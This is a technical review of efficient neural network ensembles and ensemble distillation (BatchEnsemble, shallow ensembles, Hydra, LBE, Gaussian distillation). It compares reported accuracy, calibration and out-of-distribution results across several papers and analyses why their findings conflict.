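Wen and colleagues tested four-member ensembles of a ResNet-32 with four times the standard number of filters. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* later compared the same methods on a Wide ResNet-28-10 and, for ImageNet, a ResNet-50, averaging the results over ten runs. Wen and Tran, two of BatchEnsemble's inventors, co-wrote the later paper, so it is not an independent check. The table's first two rows come from the original BatchEnsemble paper and the others from the later one.

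| Network and test set | Accuracy in %: single / BatchEnsemble / deep ensemble | ECE: single / BatchEnsemble / deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Widened ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 95.31 / 95.94 / 96.30 | 0.0327 / 0.0237 / 0.0232 |
| Widened ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 78.32 / 80.32 / 81.02 | 0.0928 / 0.0889 / 0.0682 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.0 / 96.2 / 96.6 | 0.023 / 0.020 / 0.010 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 76.1 / 77.5 / 77.9 | 0.153 / 0.129 / 0.087 |
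| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.8 / 81.5 / 82.7 | 0.085 / 0.033 / 0.021 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 51.3 / 54.1 / 54.1 | 0.239 / 0.191 / 0.138 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 / 76.5 / 77.5 | 0.0392 / 0.0532 / 0.0305 |
| ResNet-50, corrupted ImageNet | 40.5 / 41.4 / 42.1 | 0.105 / 0.120 / 0.050 |

BatchEnsemble was more accurate than a single network in every row, but its effect on calibration varied widely. With the widened ResNet-32, it achieved 95% of the deep ensemble's reduction in ECE on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet showed the opposite pattern, with 23% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. Part of this difference may be chance, since the results for the widened ResNet-32 include no measure of variation between runs.

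On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble had worse calibration than a single network and a slightly higher NLL (0.951 versus 0.943), while the deep ensemble lowered NLL to 0.877. The number of networks in that deep ensemble is unclear, because its listed parameter count of 146.7 million is not a whole multiple of one network's (it is 5.7 times as large).

BatchEnsemble was trained for 375 passes instead of 250, which might explain some of its gains in the first two rows. Wen and colleagues did not train a plain single network for 375 passes, but they trained a dropout network for that long, and it reached 95.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.89% on CIFAR-100. Out of 10,000 test images, BatchEnsemble classified only 22 more correctly than the dropout network on CIFAR-10 but 143 more on CIFAR-100, so longer training alone is a poor explanation for the CIFAR-100 result.

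BatchEnsemble's accuracy came closest to the deep ensemble's when training data were scarce. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a single network reached 69.37% accuracy, BatchEnsemble 76.75% and the deep ensemble 76.77%. With half the images, the figures were 92.20%, 92.93% and 93.01%, and with all of them, 95.22%, 95.61% and 96.09%. Wen and colleagues argue that with few examples the weights stay near their starting values, so members that start far apart remain different. They did not report calibration for the smaller training sets.

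The paper also evaluates BatchEnsemble on corrupted CIFAR-10, where it had similar accuracy to dropout and better calibration on average as severity increased. Combining the two methods gave results competitive with a deep ensemble. The out-of-distribution test used CIFAR-100 images as inputs to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both kinds of ensemble gave predictions with higher entropy than a single network, but the paper shows this only as histograms, without a detection score such as AUROC.

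*Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* mainly proposed a variant that samples the entries of each member's vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ from probability distributions instead of keeping them fixed. With Gaussian distributions, ECE was 0.008 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0166 on ImageNet, lower than for the deep ensembles in the table. The variant's weight matrices have the same form as BatchEnsemble's, so the rank-one form does not by itself prevent good calibration. However, random scaling during training may also make each member less overconfident, so a low ECE does not prove that the members disagree.

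### The 2026 comparison on ResNet-18

Zamyatin and colleagues compared four-member ResNet-18 ensembles, each trained for 75 passes over CIFAR-10. They also included a dropout network that makes four predictions per image. They tested distribution shift only on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at the highest severity, and used SVHN for the OOD images. The table gives means over five random seeds with 95% confidence intervals. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is another measure of how well a score separates familiar from OOD images, and higher is better.

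| Measure | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.941 ± 0.004 | 0.936 ± 0.001 | 0.938 ± 0.001 | 0.952 ± 0.001 |
| NLL | 0.237 ± 0.003 | 0.210 ± 0.007 | 0.230 ± 0.006 | 0.152 ± 0.003 |
| ECE | 0.034 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.032 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.002 |
| Total entropy | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.120 ± 0.005 | 0.088 ± 0.003 | 0.136 ± 0.001 |
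| Mutual information | – | 0.022 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.000 | 0.037 ± 0.001 |
| **Corrupted CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 0.558 ± 0.008 | 0.578 ± 0.002 | 0.547 ± 0.015 | 0.575 ± 0.006 |
| NLL | 2.545 ± 0.142 | 2.054 ± 0.084 | 2.357 ± 0.164 | 1.682 ± 0.045 |
| ECE | 0.323 ± 0.014 | 0.251 ± 0.009 | 0.308 ± 0.012 | 0.206 ± 0.009 |
| Total entropy | 0.327 ± 0.026 | 0.449 ± 0.031 | 0.400 ± 0.011 | 0.593 ± 0.018 |
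| Mutual information | – | 0.088 ± 0.005 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.176 ± 0.005 |
| **SVHN** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.893 ± 0.024 | 0.884 ± 0.009 | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 0.924 ± 0.011 |
| AUPR | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.932 ± 0.008 | 0.932 ± 0.015 | 0.953 ± 0.006 |
| FPR95 | 0.318 ± 0.071 | 0.324 ± 0.019 | 0.297 ± 0.061 | 0.199 ± 0.024 |
| Total entropy | 0.480 ± 0.096 | 0.608 ± 0.056 | 0.495 ± 0.100 | 0.829 ± 0.067 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.122 ± 0.016 | 0.010 ± 0.006 | 0.277 ± 0.032 |

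The intervals for BatchEnsemble and the single network overlap on every measure of accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. BatchEnsemble reduced ECE by 7% as much as the deep ensemble did on CIFAR-10 and 13% as much on corrupted CIFAR-10. Dropout improved calibration clearly more than BatchEnsemble did on both datasets, but it was not clearly better at detecting SVHN images as OOD. The deep ensemble classified about 20% of SVHN images as in-distribution, compared with about 30% for each of the other methods.

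BatchEnsemble's predictions were slightly less confident than the single network's, mostly because its members were individually less confident. On CIFAR-10, its total entropy was 0.015 higher than the single network's, and mutual information, which measures disagreement among members, accounted for only 0.002 of BatchEnsemble's total. In the deep ensemble, mutual information made up 27% of the total on CIFAR-10 and 33% on SVHN, compared with about 2% on both in BatchEnsemble.

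These results strongly support the suggestion in the title that this BatchEnsemble behaves like a single model. Members were also nearly identical in a smaller study on MNIST. BatchEnsemble's small disagreements might still be useful for detecting OOD inputs, since its mutual information was about five times as high on SVHN as on CIFAR-10, but Zamyatin and colleagues did not test mutual information as a detection score.

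### Explaining the conflict over BatchEnsemble

Zamyatin and colleagues say their results conflict with the original BatchEnsemble results mostly because the original experiments used "wider and deeper networks trained for substantially longer". But the two setups also differ in other ways.

| Setting | Original experiments, 2020 | Comparison from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-32 with four times the standard filters | ResNet-18 |
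| Passes over the data, BatchEnsemble | 375 | 75 |
| Passes over the data, single network | 250 | 75 |
| Training batch | Split among the members | Repeated for every member |
| Starting values of $r_k$ and $s_k$ | +1 or −1 at random | Gaussian around 1, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The explanation is wrong about width. The standard ResNet-32 for CIFAR has 16, 32 and 64 channels in its three stages, so the widened version has 64, 128 and 256. ResNet-18 has the same three widths plus a fourth stage with 512 channels. The widened ResNet-32 is deeper but has only about 7.4 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for ResNet-18.

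Zamyatin and colleagues also argue that much of the gain reported in 2020 came from increased capacity, because even the single network in those experiments did better than the one in the 2019 benchmark. But Wen and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same architecture, so greater capacity can explain why both did well, but not directly why BatchEnsemble did better.

Training time is a more plausible cause. Both setups used 128 images per batch, so 375 passes involved five times as many weight updates as 75. The number of images each member saw differed much less, because the 2020 setup split each batch among the members, giving each the equivalent of only about 94 passes.

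The starting values may matter even more, because random signs start the members much further apart than this Gaussian does. Stronger weight decay could also have changed which solutions the members reached. Neither paper varied these settings one at a time while measuring calibration. Zamyatin and colleagues propose repeating their analysis with the exact settings from 2020.

### A small network where BatchEnsemble did best

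Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Reliable uncertainty with cheaper neural network ensembles*, found BatchEnsemble better than a deep ensemble when the base network was a LeNet-5, an early image network. It had 80,865 parameters, far fewer than ResNet-18. The task was to recognize five kinds of industrial part, such as a hammer or a plug, in synthetic images reduced to 32 × 32 grayscale pixels. Three kinds of fork, absent from training, served as OOD inputs.

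The comparison also included two other ensembles that need less compute than a deep ensemble. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at several points in a training run whose learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble trains one network to classify several different images at once, then gives it several copies of the same image at test time. The results are averages over five runs.

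| Method | Members | Accuracy in % | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 96.61 | 0.112 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 98.12 | 0.070 |
| BatchEnsemble | 10 | 98.79 | 0.050 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 10 | 94.69 | 0.177 |
| MIMO ensemble | 4 | 95.96 | 0.117 |

BatchEnsemble also did well on the unfamiliar forks. Total entropy, which has a maximum of 2.32 bits, peaked at around 1.2 for BatchEnsemble, 1.0 for the deep ensemble and 0.2 for the single network. Mutual information rose substantially on the forks for both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble. The snapshot ensemble's entropy also peaked near 1.0, but mostly because its members were individually uncertain.

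Another test mixed familiar parts with forks and kept only predictions whose entropy was below a threshold. Every prediction on a fork counted as an error, so accuracy among the kept predictions shows how well entropy filters out the forks. At strict thresholds, accuracy was about 40% for the single network and 80% for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold.

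Thuy and Benoit score each ensemble by the harmonic mean of its members' agreement rate on familiar parts and their disagreement rate on forks, which are out-of-distribution. For example, 98% agreement and 60% disagreement give a score of 0.74. BatchEnsemble scored highest, slightly ahead of the deep ensemble.

The deep ensemble may have been at a disadvantage, because its members trained for 200 passes and BatchEnsemble for 250. The paper reports no ECE, and classifying five synthetic objects is much easier than CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Even so, the result shows that BatchEnsemble members can disagree without a large network, because the one tested has less than 1% of ResNet-18's parameters. Network size relative to the amount of training data may matter instead, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

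Thuy and Benoit repeated the batch for every member, as in the 2026 comparison, but initialized the vectors with random signs, as in the original experiments. Their results show that repeating the batch does not always make members nearly identical. This makes the starting values a more likely cause of the near-identical members in the 2026 comparison, although the network and the data also differed.

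### Heads on a shared backbone

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), tested shared-backbone ensembles, which they call Shallow Ensembles, at ImageNet scale. They benchmarked 19 methods to test whether separate scores can capture aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 passes over ImageNet and trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds. The deep ensembles had five members.

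The benchmark tested epistemic uncertainty by mixing clean ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted ones and measuring how well each method's score separated the two groups. This report calls that a test for distribution shift, though Mucsányi and colleagues call it OOD detection.

At the second of five levels of corruption severity, Shallow Ensemble did best among the methods that produce several predictions per image. Only the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, did better, and its detector had been trained on corruptions of the same severity. From the third level up, Shallow Ensemble and the deep ensemble were the two best methods.

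Disagreement between the heads does not explain Shallow Ensemble's success. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 ways of turning several predictions into one score and reported the best for each method. When they used mutual information, which measures disagreement, Shallow Ensemble fell to the level of an ordinary single network. Choosing the best score also favored methods with several predictions, because the single network had only one standard score.

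The heads made almost identical predictions on CIFAR-10. Their mean mutual information on the test images was 0.000 to three decimals, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. With only 10% of the training data, it was 0.001 for the heads and 0.161 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's 0.037 matches the value that Zamyatin and colleagues found for ResNet-18, although the network and number of members were different.

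The training loss may have contributed to this similarity. The benchmark trained the heads on the loss of their averaged prediction, not on a separate loss for each head. For the parameters $\theta_k$ that belong to head $k$ alone, the gradient is then

$$-\nabla_{\theta_k}\log \bar p(y \mid x) = -\frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j p_j(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\log p_k(y \mid x).$$

With separate losses, the fraction would be $1/K$ for every head. With the averaged loss, a head learns less from an example if it gives the true class a lower probability than the others do. If two heads give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their gradients are weighted by those same values, so the head with the larger error gets the smaller weight. On CIFAR-10, *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* found that its method generalized worse with the averaged loss than with separate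 losses, although training results were nearly the same. The Shallow Ensemble results may therefore not hold for last-layer ensembles with separate losses.

On ImageNet, mutual information also added little information beyond average member entropy, the other part of the entropy split. The rank correlation between the two was at least 0.78 across the 12 methods with several predictions, and was lowest for Shallow Ensemble. The two scores therefore ordered the images similarly, even though in theory they measure different kinds of uncertainty.

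Results on CIFAR-10 predicted results on ImageNet poorly. For nine of 13 performance measures, the rank correlation between the methods' results on the two datasets was below 0.5, and for detecting corrupted images it was 0.37. Under the mildest corruption, Shallow Ensemble's calibration improved on ImageNet but worsened markedly on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble's CIFAR-10 results are therefore limited evidence of how it performs on larger tasks. The 2020 ImageNet results, where BatchEnsemble raised accuracy but worsened calibration, support the same conclusion.

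### What benchmarks can show about cause

A benchmark compares complete training recipes, which include the network, its starting values, the training schedule and the handling of batches as well as the ensemble method. If one recipe gives better probabilities than another on a dataset, repeating the runs with different seeds can show that the difference is not due to chance. But if the recipes differ in several parts, the benchmark can't show which part is responsible.

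BatchEnsemble's rank-one matrices, which some claim make its members too similar, cannot alone explain why some BatchEnsembles work and others resemble a single network. Every BatchEnsemble result above uses these matrices, including those on industrial parts, where the members disagreed strongly on unfamiliar objects. The matrices could still limit diversity in a particular network or make training more sensitive to the starting values.

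Calibration scores are also weak evidence of disagreement between ensemble members. In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the median ECE of a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049. BatchEnsemble could likewise improve ECE by making every member less confident. The 2020 calibration tables include no measure of disagreement, such as mutual information, that could distinguish this from a true ensemble effect.

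A test of the conflict over BatchEnsemble would keep the network and dataset fixed and try every combination of two sets of starting values, two ways of handling the batch and two training lengths. With ResNet-18, five seeds and either 75 or 375 passes, the eight combinations would take about 76 hours on the GPU that Zamyatin and colleagues used, if splitting the batch cuts training time to a quarter. Training single networks for both lengths would add about eight hours and separate the effect of longer training from that of the ensemble. If mutual information on CIFAR-10 stayed near 0.002 in all eight combinations, none of these three settings could explain the conflict, and the main remaining candidates would be the network design, the weight decay and the learning rate.

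## Distillation experiments that compress an ensemble into one network

When ensemble members trained from labels are nearly identical, either their shared weights kept them from differing or training did not encourage them to differ. Distillation can help separate these explanations because each member is trained to match its own teacher. The teachers' disagreement is also known for every input, so one can measure how much of it the student reproduces.

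These experiments compare the student with its teachers on accuracy, calibration (usually measured by NLL or ECE) and disagreement (usually measured by mutual information). A student with good accuracy and calibration may not have kept the teachers' disagreement. Equal ECE is weak evidence even that calibration matches, since an underconfident teacher and an overconfident student can have the same ECE.

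### Hydra with 50 teachers

Tran and colleagues distilled ensembles of 50 networks, using small fully connected networks on MNIST and ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. They compared Hydra with two students that had the same architecture as a single teacher. One was an ordinary student trained on the teachers' average predictions. The other was a Prior Network, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of class probabilities) whose spread represents the teachers' disagreement. They averaged the students' results over three runs.

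| Model | MNIST: accuracy in % / NLL / mutual information | CIFAR-10: accuracy in % / NLL / mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50 teachers | 98.51 / 0.0439 / 0.00001 | 92.26 / 0.2392 / 0.1055 |
| Ordinary student | 98.43 / 0.0497 / – | 89.33 / 0.3598 / – |
| Prior Network | 98.42 / 0.0521 / 0.1158 | 87.31 / 0.4392 / 0.0280 |
| Hydra | 98.57 / 0.0465 / 0.00002 | 89.92 / 0.3179 / 0.0074 |

Hydra closed 55% of the NLL gap between the ordinary student and the teachers on MNIST, and 35% on CIFAR-10. Some of this gain may come from size, because Hydra's 50 heads gave it about 9 times as many parameters as the ordinary student on MNIST and 14 times as many on CIFAR-10. The comparison did not include an ordinary student of Hydra's size.

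Hydra reproduced little of the teachers' disagreement on CIFAR-10. Its mutual information was 7% of theirs, compared with 27% for the Prior Network. The ordinary MNIST test images aren't useful for this comparison because the teachers hardly disagreed on them.

Averages can hide mismatches on individual images, so Tran and colleagues also took the absolute difference between the student's and the teachers' mutual information on each image, then averaged these differences. A lower average means a closer match.

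| Test images | Prior Network | Hydra |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, moved sideways | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| MNIST, rotated | 0.294 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, OOD) | 0.164 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, moved sideways with wrap-around | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| SVHN (OOD) | 0.392 | 0.361 |

Hydra matched the teachers better on both kinds of shifted MNIST, and the Prior Network matched them better on several CIFAR-10 sets. On ordinary CIFAR-10, Hydra scored 0.098, barely better than the 0.1055 that a student with no disagreement at all would score, which is the teachers' own average. The two students' scores there also differed by much less than their standard deviations over three runs, which were 0.074 for Hydra and 0.137 for the Prior Network.

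The Prior Network's MNIST results are inconsistent. Its average mutual information on ordinary test images is 0.1158 and the teachers' is almost zero, so the average absolute difference between the two must be at least about 0.1158, but the paper reports 0.000026. At least one of these numbers is wrong, which also casts some doubt on the shifted MNIST comparison.

To test whether small heads caused the poor match on the translated CIFAR-10 images, Tran and colleagues gave each head three residual blocks instead of one. The disagreement among Hydra's heads then came closer to that among the teachers, and they judged the match better overall than the Prior Network's. Head capacity therefore seems to matter, but larger heads add many weights. If the three blocks were the last of the network's nine, a student with 50 heads would have about 38 times the weights of one network, only about a quarter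 fewer than 50 separate networks.

In regression, Hydra had a lower NLL than a student with a single Gaussian output on eight of nine tabular datasets and practically the same NLL on the ninth. The gain was largest on the ship propulsion dataset, where the teachers' NLL was −7.60, Hydra's −7.20 and the single-Gaussian student's −6.43. On Boston housing prices the gain was 0.009, about as large as the variation between runs.

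### Teachers that agree on the training data

The choice of distillation inputs may also explain why students lose the disagreement among their teachers. Hydra's loss rewards differences between heads only as far as the teachers disagree on those inputs, and teachers that fit their training data almost perfectly hardly disagree on it. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that the predictions of four ResNet-32 teachers on CIFAR-10 differed much less on training images than on test images. BatchEnsemble students distilled from these teachers, with one member per teacher, then showed very little diversity, even on test images.

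One way to make distilled students more diverse is to alter the training images so that the teachers disagree more. The method moves each image a small step in the direction that most increases a randomly weighted sum of one teacher's class probabilities. Random noise hardly affected the teachers' disagreement, but these directed changes increased it sharply, and students trained on the altered images were more diverse.

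The effect on performance was largest on CIFAR-100, where both the teachers and the BatchEnsemble student used the Wide ResNet-28-10 architecture. All NLLs in the table were computed after temperature scaling.

| Model | Accuracy in % | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 82.52 | 0.661 |
| BatchEnsemble trained from labels | 80.34 | 0.755 |
| BatchEnsemble distilled on the training images | 80.51 | 0.744 |
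| The same, with random noise | 80.39 | 0.761 |
| The same, with directed changes | 81.85 | 0.672 |

Ordinary distillation closed 12% of the NLL gap between BatchEnsemble and the teachers, and distillation with directed changes closed 88%. The student had a quarter of the teachers' parameters in both cases, so its rank-one matrices do not explain why ordinary distillation did poorly. The NLL of a half-width BatchEnsemble student, with 6% of the teachers' parameters, also improved, from 0.804 to 0.733.

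### Hydra and BatchEnsemble students compared

Park and colleagues tested both designs as students of the same teachers. For images, they distilled four Wide ResNets into students with fewer layers or fewer channels. For the BatchEnsemble student, they used the latent variant, LBE, and merged its members into one network after training.

*Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced LBE, which trains a BatchEnsemble on an ensemble of teachers and then averages its members' weights into one network. If the members are too different, the averaged weights can have a higher loss than any member's. LBE therefore starts every entry of each member's vectors $r_k$ and $s_k$ at 1 and uses weight decay to keep the entries near 1, while the different teachers make the members diverge. The results may not hold for BatchEnsembles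 whose members start with very different weights.

The comparison also includes four separate small students and Proxy-EnD², a newer method that outputs a Dirichlet distribution. Park and colleagues proposed Gaussian distillation themselves. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 100,000 small training images.

| Model | CIFAR-10: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % | CIFAR-100: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % |
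|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 94.24 / 0.154 / 0.90 | 81.36 / 0.717 / 1.41 | 68.74 / 1.281 / 3.22 |
| Four separate small students | 92.87 / 0.238 / 3.93 | 79.29 / 1.041 / 12.90 | 57.11 / 1.854 / 13.51 |
| Hydra | 93.16 / 0.266 / 4.15 | 77.42 / 1.291 / 12.70 | 56.80 / 1.750 / 2.75 |
| LBE | 93.25 / 0.248 / 4.11 | 79.58 / 1.011 / 13.42 | 46.08 / 2.240 / 2.22 |
| Proxy-EnD² | 90.92 / 0.286 / 2.08 | 67.62 / 1.236 / 7.35 | 51.64 / 2.020 / 2.77 |
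| Gaussian distillation | 93.40 / 0.225 / 2.79 | 79.68 / 0.897 / 9.45 | 58.34 / 1.674 / 1.92 |

Hydra and LBE were about equally accurate and equally badly calibrated on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, LBE had clearly better accuracy and NLL but a slightly higher ECE. Hydra did better on Tiny ImageNet, where it was almost 11 percentage points more accurate.

LBE's 23-point loss on Tiny ImageNet in Park and colleagues' experiments is probably not typical. In the 2022 experiments of Nam and colleagues, where the teachers had almost the same accuracy as Park and colleagues' teachers, an LBE student reached 67.76%, only one point below its teachers. Park and colleagues' student was shallower, with 16 layers instead of 28, but Hydra lost only 12 points at that depth. Poorly chosen training settings may explain much of LBE's loss.

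The same 2022 experiments suggest that small size is not the main reason for the students' high ECE on the CIFAR sets. Students with a teacher's full architecture had an ECE of about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 12% to 13% on CIFAR-100, whether they were BatchEnsembles, LBEs or ordinary single networks. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence with a single number, reduced these values to about 1% and 4.5%, so most of the miscalibration on familiar images was general overconfidence.

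Distribution shift made the calibration gap worse. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the full-size LBE student was almost as accurate as its teachers (72.7% against 73.2%), but its ECE was 0.203 against their 0.092. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy was 50.0% against 51.1%, and its ECE was 0.321 against 0.114. Nam and colleagues then altered the training images to make the teachers disagree where the student's members agreed. This reduced the student's ECE to 0.171 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.208 on corrupted CIFAR-100, still well above the teachers'.

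Park and colleagues also used mutual information to separate CIFAR-10 images from OOD images. On SVHN, AUROC was 0.940 for the teachers, 0.909 for the separate small students, 0.833 for LBE and 0.718 for Hydra. LBE also beat Hydra with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD sets. Merging the LBE members removes all disagreement between them, so the LBE scores must come from the members before merging, when prediction takes as much compute as an ordinary BatchEnsemble.

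#### Coverage in regression

The regression tests used 50 teachers with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and students with one hidden layer of 50 units. Here the BatchEnsemble student was the ordinary version. The table gives the percentage of true values inside each model's 95% prediction intervals, averaged over ten splits of the data.

| Dataset | Teachers | Separate small students | Hydra | BatchEnsemble | Gaussian distillation |
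|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 96.1 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Concrete strength | 95.2 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Energy use | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Wine quality | 97.5 | 95.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Power plant | 97.0 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.1 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 96.1 | 96.5 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 97.6 |

BatchEnsemble was closer to the teachers on housing, concrete and wine, Hydra was closer on energy and the robot arm, and they were equally close on the power plant. Each had the lower NLL on three of the six datasets. Matching the teachers is not always desirable. The teachers' 95% intervals for energy use contained every true value, so they were too wide, and a student that matched the teachers perfectly would have the same problem.

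#### Language models

For language, Park and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of the 2019 language model RoBERTa and distilled them into students based on its smaller version, DistilRoBERTa. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The three tasks are yes-or-no questions: whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC).

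| Model | RTE: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % | MRPC: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % | WiC: accuracy in % / NLL / ECE in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teachers | 75.1 / 0.840 / 17.7 | 87.3 / 0.344 / 4.8 | 68.0 / 0.640 / 9.1 |
| Separate small students | 67.2 / 0.674 / 13.1 | 83.1 / 0.460 / 9.8 | 65.0 / 0.767 / 16.7 |
| Hydra | 62.8 / 0.903 / 23.3 | 82.2 / 0.643 / 11.8 | 65.1 / 1.163 / 26.3 |
| LBE | 66.0 / 0.924 / 25.6 | 82.2 / 0.653 / 13.6 | 65.4 / 0.881 / 20.3 |
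| Gaussian distillation | 67.1 / 0.666 / 9.7 | 83.1 / 0.453 / 10.7 | 66.2 / 0.771 / 16.0 |

Hydra was slightly better calibrated than LBE on RTE and MRPC, and LBE was clearly better on WiC, but both were poorly calibrated. A model that always gave each answer a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.693, which is better than Hydra or LBE achieved on RTE and any student achieved on WiC. The teachers also did worse than 0.693 on RTE, so imitating them closely was not a sensible goal there.

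### Lost variation and Gaussian distillation

Park and colleagues attribute the students' low coverage to a loss of variation. They argue that small models generally vary less than large ones and that sharing weights reduces the variation further. Their results fit the second claim better than the first. On Boston housing, coverage was 2 points lower for the separate small students than for the teachers, but 6 points lower for Hydra and 5 for BatchEnsemble. When they increased the hidden layer from 50 to 100 units, the separate students kept improving while Hydra and BatchEnsemble levelled off.

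Coverage is only indirect evidence of variation, because an interval can miss the true value by being too narrow or centered in the wrong place. Hydra's root-mean-square error on Boston housing was 2.83, against 2.58 for the teachers, so larger errors account for some of the lost coverage. The paper reports neither the intervals' width nor the spread of the members' predictions. Its Hydra students also had linear heads, which are weaker than the residual blocks in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

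Gaussian distillation restores variation by learning a distribution of functions and drawing members from it. For regression, a function from this distribution has the form

$$f(x) = \mu(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \varphi_j(x)\,z_j,$$

where one student network outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and $q$ factors $\varphi_j(x)$, and each $z_j$ is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. One set of $z_j$ defines one member, for all inputs at once. The variance of the members' predictions at $x$ is the sum of the squared factors. If $\mu(x) = 10$ and the factors are 0.3 and 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the member with $z = (1, -2)$ predicts $10 + 0.3 - 0.8 = 9.5$. On an input with factors of 0.03 and 0.04, the standard deviation is only 0.05.

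Hydra with linear heads has nearly the same form, but it fits a fixed set of numbers $z$ for each teacher. Gaussian distillation treats each teacher as a random draw and fits the network by expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating the distribution of each teacher's $z$ from its predictions and adjusting the network to make the teachers' predictions more probable. For classification, the same construction gives random logits, with an extra matrix for correlations between classes. After training, one pass through the network can generate any number of members.

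The members still share one network, so Gaussian distillation does not avoid feature collapse. In the image and language tests, it also had to estimate a distribution from only four teachers.

Even so, it had the best accuracy and NLL of the students on all three image datasets, and its AUROC on SVHN was 0.936, almost equal to the teachers'. The paper's statement that it consistently beat the other methods is too strong, because Proxy-EnD² had a lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets, though it was much less accurate, and a higher AUROC with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as the OOD sets. In regression, the separate small students came closer to the teachers' coverage on three of the six datasets.

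Another experiment supports the view that distillation inputs matter. Park and colleagues split the Boston housing training data into two equal halves, trained the teachers on one, and applied Gaussian distillation with either half. Distilling with the half not used to train the teachers lowered the student's NLL from 2.63 to 2.48. Blending pairs of examples, another way of creating unseen inputs, made the results worse.

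The paper also reports gains under "distribution shift", but that test reverses the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes and retrains only the last layer. The images do not change, so the test measures how reusable the features are, not how uncertainty responds to unfamiliar images. The inventors of Gaussian distillation ran the comparison and chose the settings for the competing methods, so LBE's result on Tiny ImageNet is a reason for caution about the size of Gaussian distillation's advantage.

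### Training Hydra in one stage

Hydra+ is an attempt to avoid Hydra's two training phases. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022) present it in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, which they describe as work in progress. They train all heads from the start with a four-part loss. Three terms reward correct labels, a match with the teachers' average, and a match between each head and its own teachers. The fourth encourages diversity by penalizing similarity between each head's weights and the average weights of all heads. They found that without this term, the heads did not become diverse in a single training stage.

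The experiments distilled 20 teachers into students with 20, 10 or 5 heads. In students with fewer than 20 heads, each head copied several teachers. The Hydra baseline was also trained in one stage, unlike the original method. On CIFAR-10, each head consisted of the last two blocks of a ResNet-18.

| Model | SVHN: error in % / ECE in % | CIFAR-10: error in % / ECE in % |
|---|---|---|
| 20 teachers | 7.20 / 3.81 | 10.92 / 4.62 |
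| Hydra, 20 heads | 7.49 / 3.10 | 11.44 / 4.83 |
| Hydra+, 20 heads | 7.56 / 3.08 | 11.54 / 3.74 |
| Hydra+, 10 heads | 7.59 / 3.14 | 11.37 / 4.98 |
| Hydra+, 5 heads | 7.67 / 3.69 | 11.29 / 6.47 |

With 20 heads, Hydra+ was better calibrated than Hydra on CIFAR-10 and about the same on SVHN, with similar errors on both. Reducing the number of heads on CIFAR-10 slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration. A head that copies four teachers mostly learns their average, so it loses the disagreement among them.

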